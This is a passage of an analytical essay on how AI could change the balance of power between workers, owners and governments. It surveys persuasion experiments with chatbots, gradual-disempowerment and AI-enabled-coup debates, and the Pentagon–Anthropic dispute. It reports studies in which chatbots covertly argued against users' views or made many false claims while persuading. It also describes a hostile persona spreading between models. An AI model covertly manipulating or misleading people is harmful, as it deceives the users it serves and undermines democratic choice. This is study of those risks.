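These preferences could keep many people in work. Suppose a country's income grows from 100 to 1,000 while the labor share falls from 60% to 20%, and all the remaining labor income comes from jobs in which customers want a person. Workers' total income would rise from 60 to 200, but they would depend on spending by the people who owned the machines. If they went on strike, concerts and church services would stop but factories and data centers would keep running, so even with high pay they would lack the power that coal miners once had.

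The law also reserves some jobs for people. Many countries require a human judge to pass sentence and a licensed doctor to prescribe certain drugs, whether or not software could do it just as well. Judges and doctors could stop the courts and hospitals by refusing to work, but a government could change the law to break the strike, unless voters, courts or other workers prevented it.

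## Belief, legitimacy and persuasion

A government that changes the law to break a strike still needs people to obey the new law. It can pay or threaten them, but it needs to do less of either if they think it has a right to make the law. Social scientists call this belief legitimacy. It helps explain why most taxpayers pay without a visit from a collector, and why soldiers stay loyal to a ruler who could never punish them all.

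Suppose a government imposes a night curfew on a city of a million people, and the police spend $100 on each person who breaks it. If people think the curfew is rightful, 10,000 break it, at a cost of $1 million a night. If they don't, 200,000 break it, at a cost of $20 million. Legitimacy is worth up to $19 million a night to the government, so it can afford to give a lot to anyone who can supply it.

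### Clerics, merchants and the printing press

In *Rulers, Religion, and Riches*, Rubin (2017) studied what rulers gave in return for legitimacy. Clerics can tell the faithful to obey, and a parliament can make a law seem binding by approving it, but each expects a say in policy. Rubin argued that the circumstances of Islam's early history made it "more conducive to legitimizing rule than Christianity" (quoted in Chaney's 2017 review of the book). Rulers in the Middle East therefore relied more on religious authorities and had less reason to bargain with merchants. The clerics used their influence to block lending at interest and the printing press, among other things.

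Printing is the best-known part of Rubin's evidence. Presses spread quickly through Europe after 1450, but Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, note that the Ottomans took almost three centuries to permit printing in Ottoman Turkish. The Ottomans adopted firearms quickly, so they did not dislike new technology in general. *Guns and Books* argues that guns increased the sultan's net revenue and made revolt less attractive, while printing would have made revolution more likely and weakened the religious authorities whose support helped him rule cheaply. The Ottomans allowed printing in the eighteenth century, after other sources of legitimacy had emerged. As in Hirschman's account of trade, the clerics lost influence once the sultan had alternatives to them.

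Rubin argues that in Europe, printing helped the Reformation succeed, and that Protestant rulers could no longer rely on the Catholic Church to endorse them. Henry VIII of England used acts of Parliament to break with Rome and settle who would succeed him. Parliament represented landowners and merchants, who gained influence over policy as monarchs came to need its approval. Rubin sees this as one reason the modern economy began in England and the Dutch Republic.

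Low demand may also have delayed Ottoman printing. The first Ottoman Turkish press opened in the 1720s and published only 17 works in its founder's lifetime. But Jews had printed Hebrew books in Istanbul since the 1490s, so the sultans did tolerate presses that posed no threat to Muslim scholars, as Rubin's account would predict. The larger comparison between regions is harder to interpret because sultans also had slave soldiers, which Blaydes and Chaney use to explain much the same difference, and because the English Parliament was centuries old before the Reformation. Rubin's evidence better supports the narrower claim that a ruler who gets legitimacy mainly from one group may let that group veto policies that would benefit everyone else.

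### Autocrats who want to seem competent

Many recent autocrats have tried to win public approval directly. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, collected data on leaders who took power in non-democracies after 1945 and lasted at least five years. They found that later leaders used less open violence.

| | Earlier leaders | Leaders who took power in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62% (took power in the 1980s) | 28% |
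| More than 1,000 political prisoners in the peak year | 59% (took power in the 1970s) | 16% |
| First took office through an election | 14% (took power in the 1970s) | 56% |

Official ideologies also became rarer. In 1983, 42% of non-democracies had one, compared with about 20% in the 1990s and 2000s.

In Guriev and Treisman's theory, the public wants a competent ruler, but only a small, well-informed elite can observe competence directly. An incompetent ruler survives by censoring this elite or buying its silence, and by spreading propaganda. Peru's intelligence chief in the 1990s, for example, paid television stations million-dollar bribes. Censorship, bribes and propaganda use money that could have raised living standards, the public's main evidence of competence. Gallup polls fit the idea of an informed elite. Highly educated people are more likely than others to approve of their government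 in democracies, but tend to be more critical of it in authoritarian states.

Visible violence can ruin a ruler's image. Guriev and Treisman cite a study of 46 cases between 1989 and 2011 in which a government killed more than 25 people while suppressing an unarmed protest. The killings brought more people into the streets in 30% of cases and led members of the security forces to defect in 17%.

Guriev and Treisman also compared leaders' speeches. Words about violence made up 1.41% of the words in speeches by openly repressive dictators such as Stalin and Franco, 0.51% for informational autocrats such as Hugo Chávez, and 0.65% for democratic leaders. Informational autocrats talked about the economy and public services at least as much as democrats did. The comparison covers only 18 leaders, and the informational autocrats were picked for their low levels of repression, so it describes how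 such rulers talk but can't establish how common they are.

The data on killings end in 2015, and some of these rulers have since become more openly repressive. Russia has jailed many critics of its invasion of Ukraine, and Guriev and Treisman note that Turkey detained tens of thousands of people after a coup attempt in 2016. Autocrats seem to manage information when it costs them less than terror, and they can switch between the two. AI could make propaganda cheaper, so that paying for it lowered living standards less, but it could also make repression cheaper. A chatbot that gave ordinary people the information the elite already had would work against the government, unless the government controlled it.

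### What campaign money buys

Election campaigns offer a more direct test of how well money buys belief, because researchers can randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments from the United States with nine of their own. The experiments covered mail, phone calls, door-to-door visits and advertising.

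In the last two months before a general election, campaign contact had an average effect of about zero on which candidate people chose. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that contact persuades one voter in 800, and the most optimistic figure they think the evidence allows is one in 175. If each contact cost $10, a vote would cost $8,000 at the first rate and $1,750 at the second. Contact earlier in the year often had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect was gone by election day.

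Kalla and Broockman think the party label is the main reason campaigns change few votes in general elections. By the last weeks of a campaign, most voters have heard the arguments and know which party they prefer, so another leaflet adds little. Campaigns did change votes in primaries and ballot measures, which lack a party label. The average effect in ballot measures was about three percentage points.

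Money can still influence elections by getting more of a campaign's supporters to vote, and the experiments didn't test what happens when a candidate changes position or gets better media coverage. But a donor who spends money in October to change people's minds about a well-known candidate will mostly waste it.

### Persuasion by AI

Experiments with AI have found much larger effects. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and raised agreement with the position by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. In one experiment, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

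A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model had written. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes some models more persuasive than others:

- **Size.** A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive.
- **Later training.** Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.
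- **Choosing among replies.** The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best, and sent that one. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o.
- **Instructions.** Models that received instructions to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.
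- **Personal information.** Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and more of those claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the best methods would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

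AI can also change people's views of political candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged messages with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, about a third of the initial shift remained weeks later.

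By 2026, AI systems were more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. The UK AI Security Institute's *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers nearly 20,000 such conversations and compares AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems moved people's views about five points further than the humans did. They also persuaded people to give more real money to Save the Children than canvassers did, even though the canvassers' firm had seven years' experience raising money for the charity. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, about 14% of AI's effect on attitudes remained. They detected no effect of either AI or canvassers on a new decision to donate about four and a half months after the conversation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable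 immediate effects on both political opinions and behavior.

### Getting people to listen

People in these experiments had agreed to take part and were usually paid, whereas a voter at home can close the chat window. Lin and colleagues' participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not hold in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

Suppose a campaign invites a million voters to talk with its chatbot, the conversation changes the vote of one in ten who accept, and a third of those changes last until election day. If 2% accept, the campaign gains about 670 votes, or one for every 1,500 people invited. That rate is lower than Kalla and Broockman's best guess for ordinary contact. If half accept, the campaign gains nearly 17,000 votes, or one for every 60 people invited.

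A company can try to persuade people through a chatbot they already use, without inviting them to a separate conversation. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in a field experiment with 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved them by 0.034 standard deviations. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the two effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument.

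*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence that AI is changing minds on a large scale outside experiments, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. It may be too early to tell. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that millions of Americans were asking chatbots about the 2026 elections, and that some chatbots recommended candidates. People who ask for advice choose to listen to the answer, so a reply to a direct question about how to vote could have much more effect than one of Kalla's hidden arguments, slipped into a conversation about a mortgage.

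### What elites would do with cheap persuasion

Most researchers study whether persuasion works. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models how a political elite would shape public opinion if doing so were cheap. Each year the elite wants one of two policies, depending on circumstances, and it can carry out a policy only if at least half the public supports it. It can pay to move opinion, and large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

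Suppose getting the policy it wants is worth 100 to the elite each year. This year it wants a policy that 80% of people already support, but there is an even chance that next year it will want the opposite. If moving opinion by *n* points costs *n*², lowering support from 80% to 50% would cost 900, far more than the policy is worth, so the elite does not try to change opinion.

Now suppose AI cuts the cost to *n*²/25. The reversal would cost 36, so if the elite does nothing this year, it expects to pay 18 next year. It could instead pay 4 now to lower support to 70%. A reversal from there would cost 16, or 8 on average, so the expected total is 12. The elite therefore persuades a tenth of the population to stop supporting a policy that the elite itself supports, because a more evenly divided public is cheaper to turn around later. In Kunievsky's model, a single elite never moves opinion away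 from an even split, and it moves opinion toward that split faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

This changes if two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, because a divided public is also easy for the next government to sway. Each elite may then want a majority so large that its rival would not find it worthwhile to reverse it. In the table, the policy is again worth 100.

| Cost of moving opinion by 10 points | Largest shift a rival would pay for | Support needed to deter the rival |
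|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points | 60% |
| 25 | 20 points | 70% |
| 4 | 50 points | 100% |

Somewhat cheaper persuasion can give a government a reason to build a broader consensus. But if persuasion becomes very cheap, no realistic majority is safe, and in Kunievsky's simulations both elites go back to keeping the public evenly divided.

Nobody has tested the model against real elites. It assumes that they can reliably move opinion in either direction and that the public and the press do not respond. Kalla's experiment suggests that persuasion is still not nearly as cheap as the model assumes. The model also assumes that elites always need a majority, but an elite that could impose its policy without one would have no reason to spend anything on shaping opinion.

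### What belief is worth to a ruler

Cheaper persuasion would help people with money gain cultural power, but their rivals could buy it too. Hackenburg and colleagues increased the persuasiveness of a model small enough to run on a laptop, so a minor party could do the same. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes American campaigns experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters. If both sides in an election have equally good chatbots, much of their effect may cancel out. Groups with no organization or money would still lose ground to both.

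Access to an audience is harder to copy than a persuasive model. The hidden arguments in Kalla's experiment moved opinion by one point. If a company had the same effect on half a country's voters on some policy, national opinion would shift by half a point, which could decide a close referendum. A rival with an equally good model but no users couldn't reach those voters with counterarguments. The company might lose many of its customers, though, if anyone found out.

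Automation could also make belief less valuable. In the curfew example, suppose cameras and patrol robots reduce the cost of dealing with each offender from $100 to $5. A curfew that people accept then costs $50,000 a night, and one they reject costs $1 million. Legitimacy is now worth at most $950,000 a night to the government, a twentieth of its earlier value.

Anyone who can deliver other people's obedience would then have less to offer. The Ottoman clerics could block the printing press because the sultan needed them to keep his subjects content. A popular preacher or union leader today can ask a government for concessions in return for calming a crowd, and the government may hesitate to harm someone with many followers. The murder of the priest Jerzy Popiełuszko by Poland's security services in 1984 set off demonstrations. A government that didn't need its people's work and had machines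 to police the streets could have much less to fear from the same anger.

Some people's beliefs would still matter to such a government, especially those of the technicians and officers who could turn its machines against it. It might spend heavily to keep a few thousand people loyal and ignore everyone else's opinions. Where elections still decide who governs, every voter's opinion matters, even if that voter has no job. Cheap persuasion is therefore a greater danger while votes still count. If they stopped counting, a ruler would have less reason to deceive or please the public.

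### Would culture drift away from people?

Kulveit and colleagues extend the concern about political persuasion to culture as a whole. They compare cultural change to biological evolution, with ideas and customs competing to spread. Many, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Harmful ones spread too, but an ideology that ruined its followers usually disappeared when their community failed. AI could remove this limit, because an idea could keep spreading among AI systems even if it harmed people.

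Sydney is an early example of a character spreading from one AI model to others. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes behaved as this moody, hostile character. Users and journalists published the conversations, which became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce Sydney in models from other companies. The character did little harm, but it spread partly because models reproduce it easily.

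Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture to the present situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and wider audiences for their art than before but little influence over the states around them. They don't expect human culture to vanish at once.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that culture has so far had to keep people productive and that AI would remove this constraint. But it argues that people would still decide what to watch and buy. Even if AI made nearly all films, songs and news, producers would have to please humans as long as humans owned most of the wealth. People whose habits harmed them would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing. An ideology in favor of human extinction would also have trouble attracting followers,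 since people have strong instincts against dying.

The decline of smoking suggests that this kind of correction can work but may take decades. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, the year after the Surgeon General warned that cigarettes cause lung cancer, and just over a tenth do now. Smokers always had their own money and could choose what to buy, but the decline also took cigarette taxes, advertising bans and public health campaigns, and millions died in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed up cultural change, so a harmful product might spread and be replaced by another before anyone could see what it had done to its users.

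The reply also depends on people having money to spend. Even according to the reply, AI would concentrate wealth, and culture could become much more hostile to humans if they lost their wealth and legal protection. A small group of owners might get excellent films and honest advice from AI while everyone else got whatever was cheapest to make. Much of what poorer people watch is free because advertisers pay for it, but they pay little to reach people who can't afford to buy anything.

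## Whether owners of AI keep power over the state

People who live by their work could lose influence in most of these exchanges. Owners of capital have other ways to influence a government, and AI could make their capital far more productive. They might therefore keep their power over the state after everyone else had lost it, although very wealthy people have sometimes lost such power too.

### Do all people lose power, or only most?

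Kulveit and colleagues expect people in general to lose power. Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if AI did all the work, nobody would earn wages, but people would still receive income from the data centers, factories and robots they owned. Companies might pay AI systems too, but new copies are so easy to make that competition could push their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could tax whatever was left. People as a whole would then keep nearly all income, although most might receive very little.

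Davidson sees the same pattern in government. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the countries where those companies operate. They would have AI advisers to warn them if competition was about to strip them of power, and they are few enough to agree on how to stop it. Davidson accepts that states might neglect citizens whose work they no longer need, and that this could concentrate power without anyone seizing it. But in notes he calls very rough, he guesses that extreme concentration of power, or a catastrophe caused by AI with goals nobody intended, is about ten times more likely than everyone ending up powerless while AI does what its developers intend.

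Drago and Laine also expect capital to matter more than ever. Talent is hard to buy today. Brilliant mathematicians are rare, an investor who knows little mathematics can't easily identify them, and many of them care more about their own ideas than about pay. With AI, anyone who could afford the chips could run a thousand copies of an AI mathematician and give them even the dullest problems. Talented people without money would lose their main way of rising, so whoever owned the most capital when AI replaced labor might stay ahead permanently.

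Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied to Davidson that formal ownership and office do not guarantee control. Medieval kings had a great deal of say over taxes and could spend the revenue. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the present king has neither power. Kulveit expects government AI systems to serve the institution, as many officials do now, so leaders might end up approving decisions they had no real part in making. He believes systems that served a president personally would create a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. He also doubts that wealth protects rich people's judgment, since he thinks people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous accounts for a little money influence what Elon Musk believes.

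The comparison with kings supports only part of his case. English kings lost power to people who wanted it and were willing to fight for it, as when Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649. AI systems that wanted nothing for themselves would not take power from their owners in this way, although institutions might still change gradually.

Kulveit's other example is about investment. When technology changes rapidly, owners may not know which assets will become valuable. The AI researcher Beren Millidge made this argument in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), using the English landed aristocracy as an example. When industrialization began, aristocrats owned most of the country's wealth, dominated Parliament and could have bought the new industries. Yet much of the new wealth went to manufacturers, merchants and bankers. From the 1870s, railways and steamships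 brought cheap American grain to Britain, and rents fell. In 1909 the House of Lords rejected a budget that taxed land and high incomes, and two years later Parliament took away the Lords' power to block such bills.

Some aristocrats did well. The Grosvenor family, which owned land that became some of the most expensive districts in London, is still among the richest in Britain. AI advisers might help more owners to choose well next time. The aristocracy also lost its veto to a government elected by millions of men, and owners might not face that threat if mass voting no longer mattered. The aristocracy's decline is therefore a good reason to doubt that today's rich will keep their power, but a weaker reason to expect that no human will hold power, because the aristocrats lost out to other people.

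### How money becomes influence over policy

Companies and other groups spent about $4.4 billion on lobbying the US federal government in 2024. A lobbyist can give a legislator information, draft wording for a bill and keep attention on a tax clause that few voters will hear about. A 2004 law let American companies bring home foreign profits at a much lower tax rate. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz calculated that companies that had lobbied for it saved about $220 for every dollar they spent. This was one successful campaign, so the usual return is probably far lower.

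Campaign money can buy access to officials even when it changes few votes. In a 2016 experiment, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All of these members were donors, but the group told only some of the offices that they were. Those offices made senior staff or the member of Congress available three to four times as often as the other offices did. The experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed any policy.

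AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on elections. In 2025 some of them launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favor strict AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. When rich donors disagree, some of their spending cancels out, but both sides help decide which issues candidates have to talk about.

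The best-known study of unequal influence is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They compared opinion surveys on 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002 with what the US government then did. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that about one in five affluent Americans favored, and about 45% of those that four in five favored. Once they took account of what affluent Americans and interest groups wanted, the views of the average citizen made almost no difference.

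The main criticism is that affluent and average Americans usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the data and found that the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. The rich got their way on 53% of those and the middle class on 47%. Gilens and Page also defined "affluent" as the 90th percentile of income, about $146,000 a year in 2012. Most people at that level are well-paid workers, so the study tells us little about billionaires. AI could take away these workers' salaries too.

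Owners can also pressure a government without talking to it. When François Mitterrand became president of France in 1981, his government raised the minimum wage, nationalized banks and large companies, and introduced a wealth tax. Investors moved money abroad, and the franc came under heavy pressure. The investors didn't need to organize to do this, which is the advantage over workers that Usmani described. The government devalued the franc three times and turned to austerity in 1983. Investors' dislike of the program was only part of the cause, because inflation and a trade deficit had also weakened the franc.

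A company can have still more influence if it controls something a government needs immediately. In 2022 Ukraine's army relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX. Musk refused a request to switch it on near Russian-occupied Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. He could do this because Ukraine had no comparable service. In 2023 the US defense department signed its own contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave the US government more say over how it operated.

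### Khodorkovsky and Ma

Russian businessmen learned how quickly this kind of influence can disappear. In 1995 the government, short of money, let a few bankers acquire large stakes in state companies very cheaply, and the next year many of them paid for President Boris Yeltsin's reelection campaign. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank gained control of the oil company Yukos, and by 2003 he was the richest man in Russia. He funded opposition parties, complained to President Vladimir Putin on television about official corruption, and discussed selling a large stake in Yukos to an American oil company.

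In October 2003 armed agents arrested Khodorkovsky on his plane at a Siberian airport. The state demanded billions of dollars in back taxes from Yukos and auctioned its main oil-producing unit. An unknown company won the auction, and the state oil company Rosneft bought it within days. A court sent Khodorkovsky to prison for fraud and tax evasion, and he stayed there until Putin pardoned him in 2013. He had paid for the support of politicians and for newspaper coverage, but he had no control over the police. His most valuable assets were oil fields, which he could not move out of the state's reach, whereas Bates and Lien's merchants could move their wool.

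In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, gave a speech in Shanghai in which he criticized China's financial regulators and accused its banks of thinking like pawnshops. His payments and lending company, Ant Group, was days away from selling about $37 billion of shares, which would have been the largest such sale ever. Regulators summoned him, the stock exchange suspended the sale, and he stayed out of public view for almost three months. The authorities later fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and in 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant. Regulators also had a real concern, because Ant arranged huge numbers of loans but left most of the risk with banks.

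The Chinese government did not take all of Jack Ma's wealth, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited him to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs. By then growth had slowed and China wanted private companies to invest, particularly in technology. Owners can therefore regain some standing when a ruler needs them, though Xi decided how much Ma regained.

### What it means to own a data center

In both countries, owners lost out to officials who could give orders to police, courts and regulators. Property is a claim that the state enforces. A company owns a data center in the sense that a registry lists it as the owner, a court will uphold the listing, and police will remove anyone who breaks in. An owner without an army depends on a ruler who has one to respect the claim, and the ruler has to gain something by doing so.

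Rulers often gain more by taxing a company than by seizing it. The economist Mancur Olson compared a settled ruler to a bandit who stays in one place and lets his victims prosper so that he can keep taking a share. Suppose an AI company makes $10 billion a year in profit and pays $3 billion of it in tax. If a ruler seized the company and its engineers left, profits might fall to $2 billion, and the ruler would lose $1 billion a year. But if AI systems could run the company without those engineers, profits might fall only to $9 billion, and the ruler would gain $6 billion a year. Seizure would still lose the ruler money if it scared other companies into cutting investment so much that the government lost more than $6 billion a year in tax.

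Kulveit argued that people would depend more on the state's protection of property if they lived on capital income. Davidson replied that property already depends entirely on the state. Someone defending Kulveit pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. Both sides are right, since the law would be no weaker than before but its failure would do far more damage.

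Courts can protect owners even from a wartime president. In 1952, Harry Truman seized most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he returned them the same day. The steel companies had no force of their own and got their mills back because Truman obeyed the Court. He might have expected trouble from Congress and his own officials if he had defied the ruling.

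### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US defense department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic over which military uses an AI supplier may refuse. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company had a top secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the military allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

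In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. The department objected to a private company having a veto over lawful military operations. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defense, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

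These threats rested on opposite claims, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. They also show that being indispensable is risky, because a government that badly needs a product has more reason to force its owner to supply it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the military and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and in early March the department formally declared it a supply chain risk.

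#### What each side could withhold

Anthropic had less power to withhold its models than the word "veto" suggests. The district court found that once the military had installed a model, Anthropic could not see users' prompts, change the model or switch it off. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. The company could refuse to supply new models or help with existing ones, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department could also buy from Anthropic's competitors, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break with Anthropic.

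Replacing Claude still took time. The department missed its end-of-August target because so many systems used the model, the South Korean news site iNews24 reported in October, citing the BBC. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), officials described a fast-tracked move of classified work to other models. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the military contractor Palantir, said in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) that the change had no effect on operations. Palantir has a commercial interest in reassuring its military customers, but nobody has shown that an operation failed for lack of Claude.

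The government could deprive Anthropic of much more than a $200 million agreement. The company feared that a full ban would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, mostly because contractors and other customers would leave. More than a hundred business customers contacted it about the ban. A government that can tell a supplier's other customers whom to deal with can therefore have far more power over the supplier than its own purchases give it.

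Even so, officials kept talking to Anthropic. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his deputies wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it offered for defending computer networks, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. The court cited news reports that the National Security Agency was starting to use Mythos. Having a model that competitors could not yet match apparently restored some of Anthropic's influence within weeks.

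#### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and that the government no longer claimed Claude was riskier than other AI models. She noted that the department could still choose another supplier.

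The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in its *Order* (2026) of April 8 to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the department. The majority accepted that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* reports.

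On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, because it had reversed several earlier rulings that favored the executive branch.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sides with the department, arguing that the military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. But Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, reports that a bipartisan group of 17 former US officials warned that the appeals court's ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". A company that expects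 such a penalty for refusing may never refuse, even if it thinks its product will kill the wrong people.

Anthropic's dispute with the military is only weak evidence about governments with much more capable AI. But Anthropic's refusal, like Microsoft's in Israel, would have mattered far more if competitors such as OpenAI and Google had refused too. If one company were years ahead of the others, the government might have to accept its terms or try to take it over. Judges limited what the government could do to Anthropic, but none ordered the military to keep buying from it or to follow its two restrictions.

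### Can data centers leave?

Investors in Mitterrand's France could send their money abroad within a day. The owner of an AI company can move some of its assets that quickly. A trained model is a set of files, which the company can copy to another country in hours. Engineers can emigrate unless the government stops them at the border. The owner could in principle ship out the chips, which account for most of a data center's cost, but customs officers can stop a shipment more easily than a file transfer. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips.

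The owner's bargaining position weakens once the data center is built. Suppose one costs $50 billion to build, lasts five years, brings in $20 billion a year and costs $4 billion a year to run. Ignoring interest, the owner will build it only if taxes stay below $6 billion a year. Once the $50 billion is spent, the owner does better to keep operating as long as taxes stay below $16 billion a year. The government can therefore promise low taxes and raise them later. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain and used it to explain why so many countries rewrote their contracts with foreign mining and oil companies.

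An oil field can produce for decades, but AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a government that breaks its promise to an owner may soon be left with an outdated data center and no one willing to replace the chips. This gives owners some protection as long as they can build elsewhere. Governments compete for data centers, and most US states exempt them from some sales taxes. But few countries have enough spare electricity and access to advanced chips for the largest ones, so an owner who wanted to leave might struggle to find room elsewhere. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters.

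Data centers are also easy to find and hard to defend. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Owners can keep copies of their models in several countries, but they need a government to defend the buildings where the models run. They could hire guards or buy armed robots, but a government that still controlled its own forces would probably stop them long before they had enough to defend a data center against an army.

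## Which checks on rulers would survive

A government that can stop an AI company from raising an army may itself have no remaining checks. Ordinary people, courts, rival powers and rulers' own consciences have restrained governments, and AI would affect each differently.

### What each check rests on

Many checks rest on the ruler's need for people. Others rest on rules and offices, on rivalry, or on the ruler's values.

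| Check | What it rests on | What AI would have to do to remove it | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding taxes | Need for people: the government lives on many people's incomes | Earn most taxable income for the state or a few owners | Widely held shares in AI companies |
| Strikes | Need for people: employers can't replace their workers | Do the essential jobs, including physical ones | Control of a bottleneck, such as a chip factory |
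| Refusing military service | Need for people: war takes large armies | Fight, and also build and repair the weapons | Little, except suppliers who can stop deliveries |
| Refusal by soldiers and police | Need for people: force at home takes many hands | Carry out any order against a crowd | Several officials' approval for major uses of force |
| Everyday disobedience | Need for people: punishing everyone costs too much | Make it cheap to watch and punish people | Limits on surveillance that courts can enforce |
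| Elections | Rules: officials count fairly and losers leave | Let a loser stay in office without officials' help | AI systems that stop obeying a president whose term has ended |
| Courts | Rules: officials carry out judgments | Carry out the ruler's orders in defiance of a judgment | AI systems that follow the law |
| Legislatures | Rules: the government needs their votes for money and laws | Give the government its own income and expertise | AI that works for the legislature |
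| Rival elites and companies | Rivalry: several groups hold money or force | Give one group a lead that the others can't match | Several competing AI suppliers |
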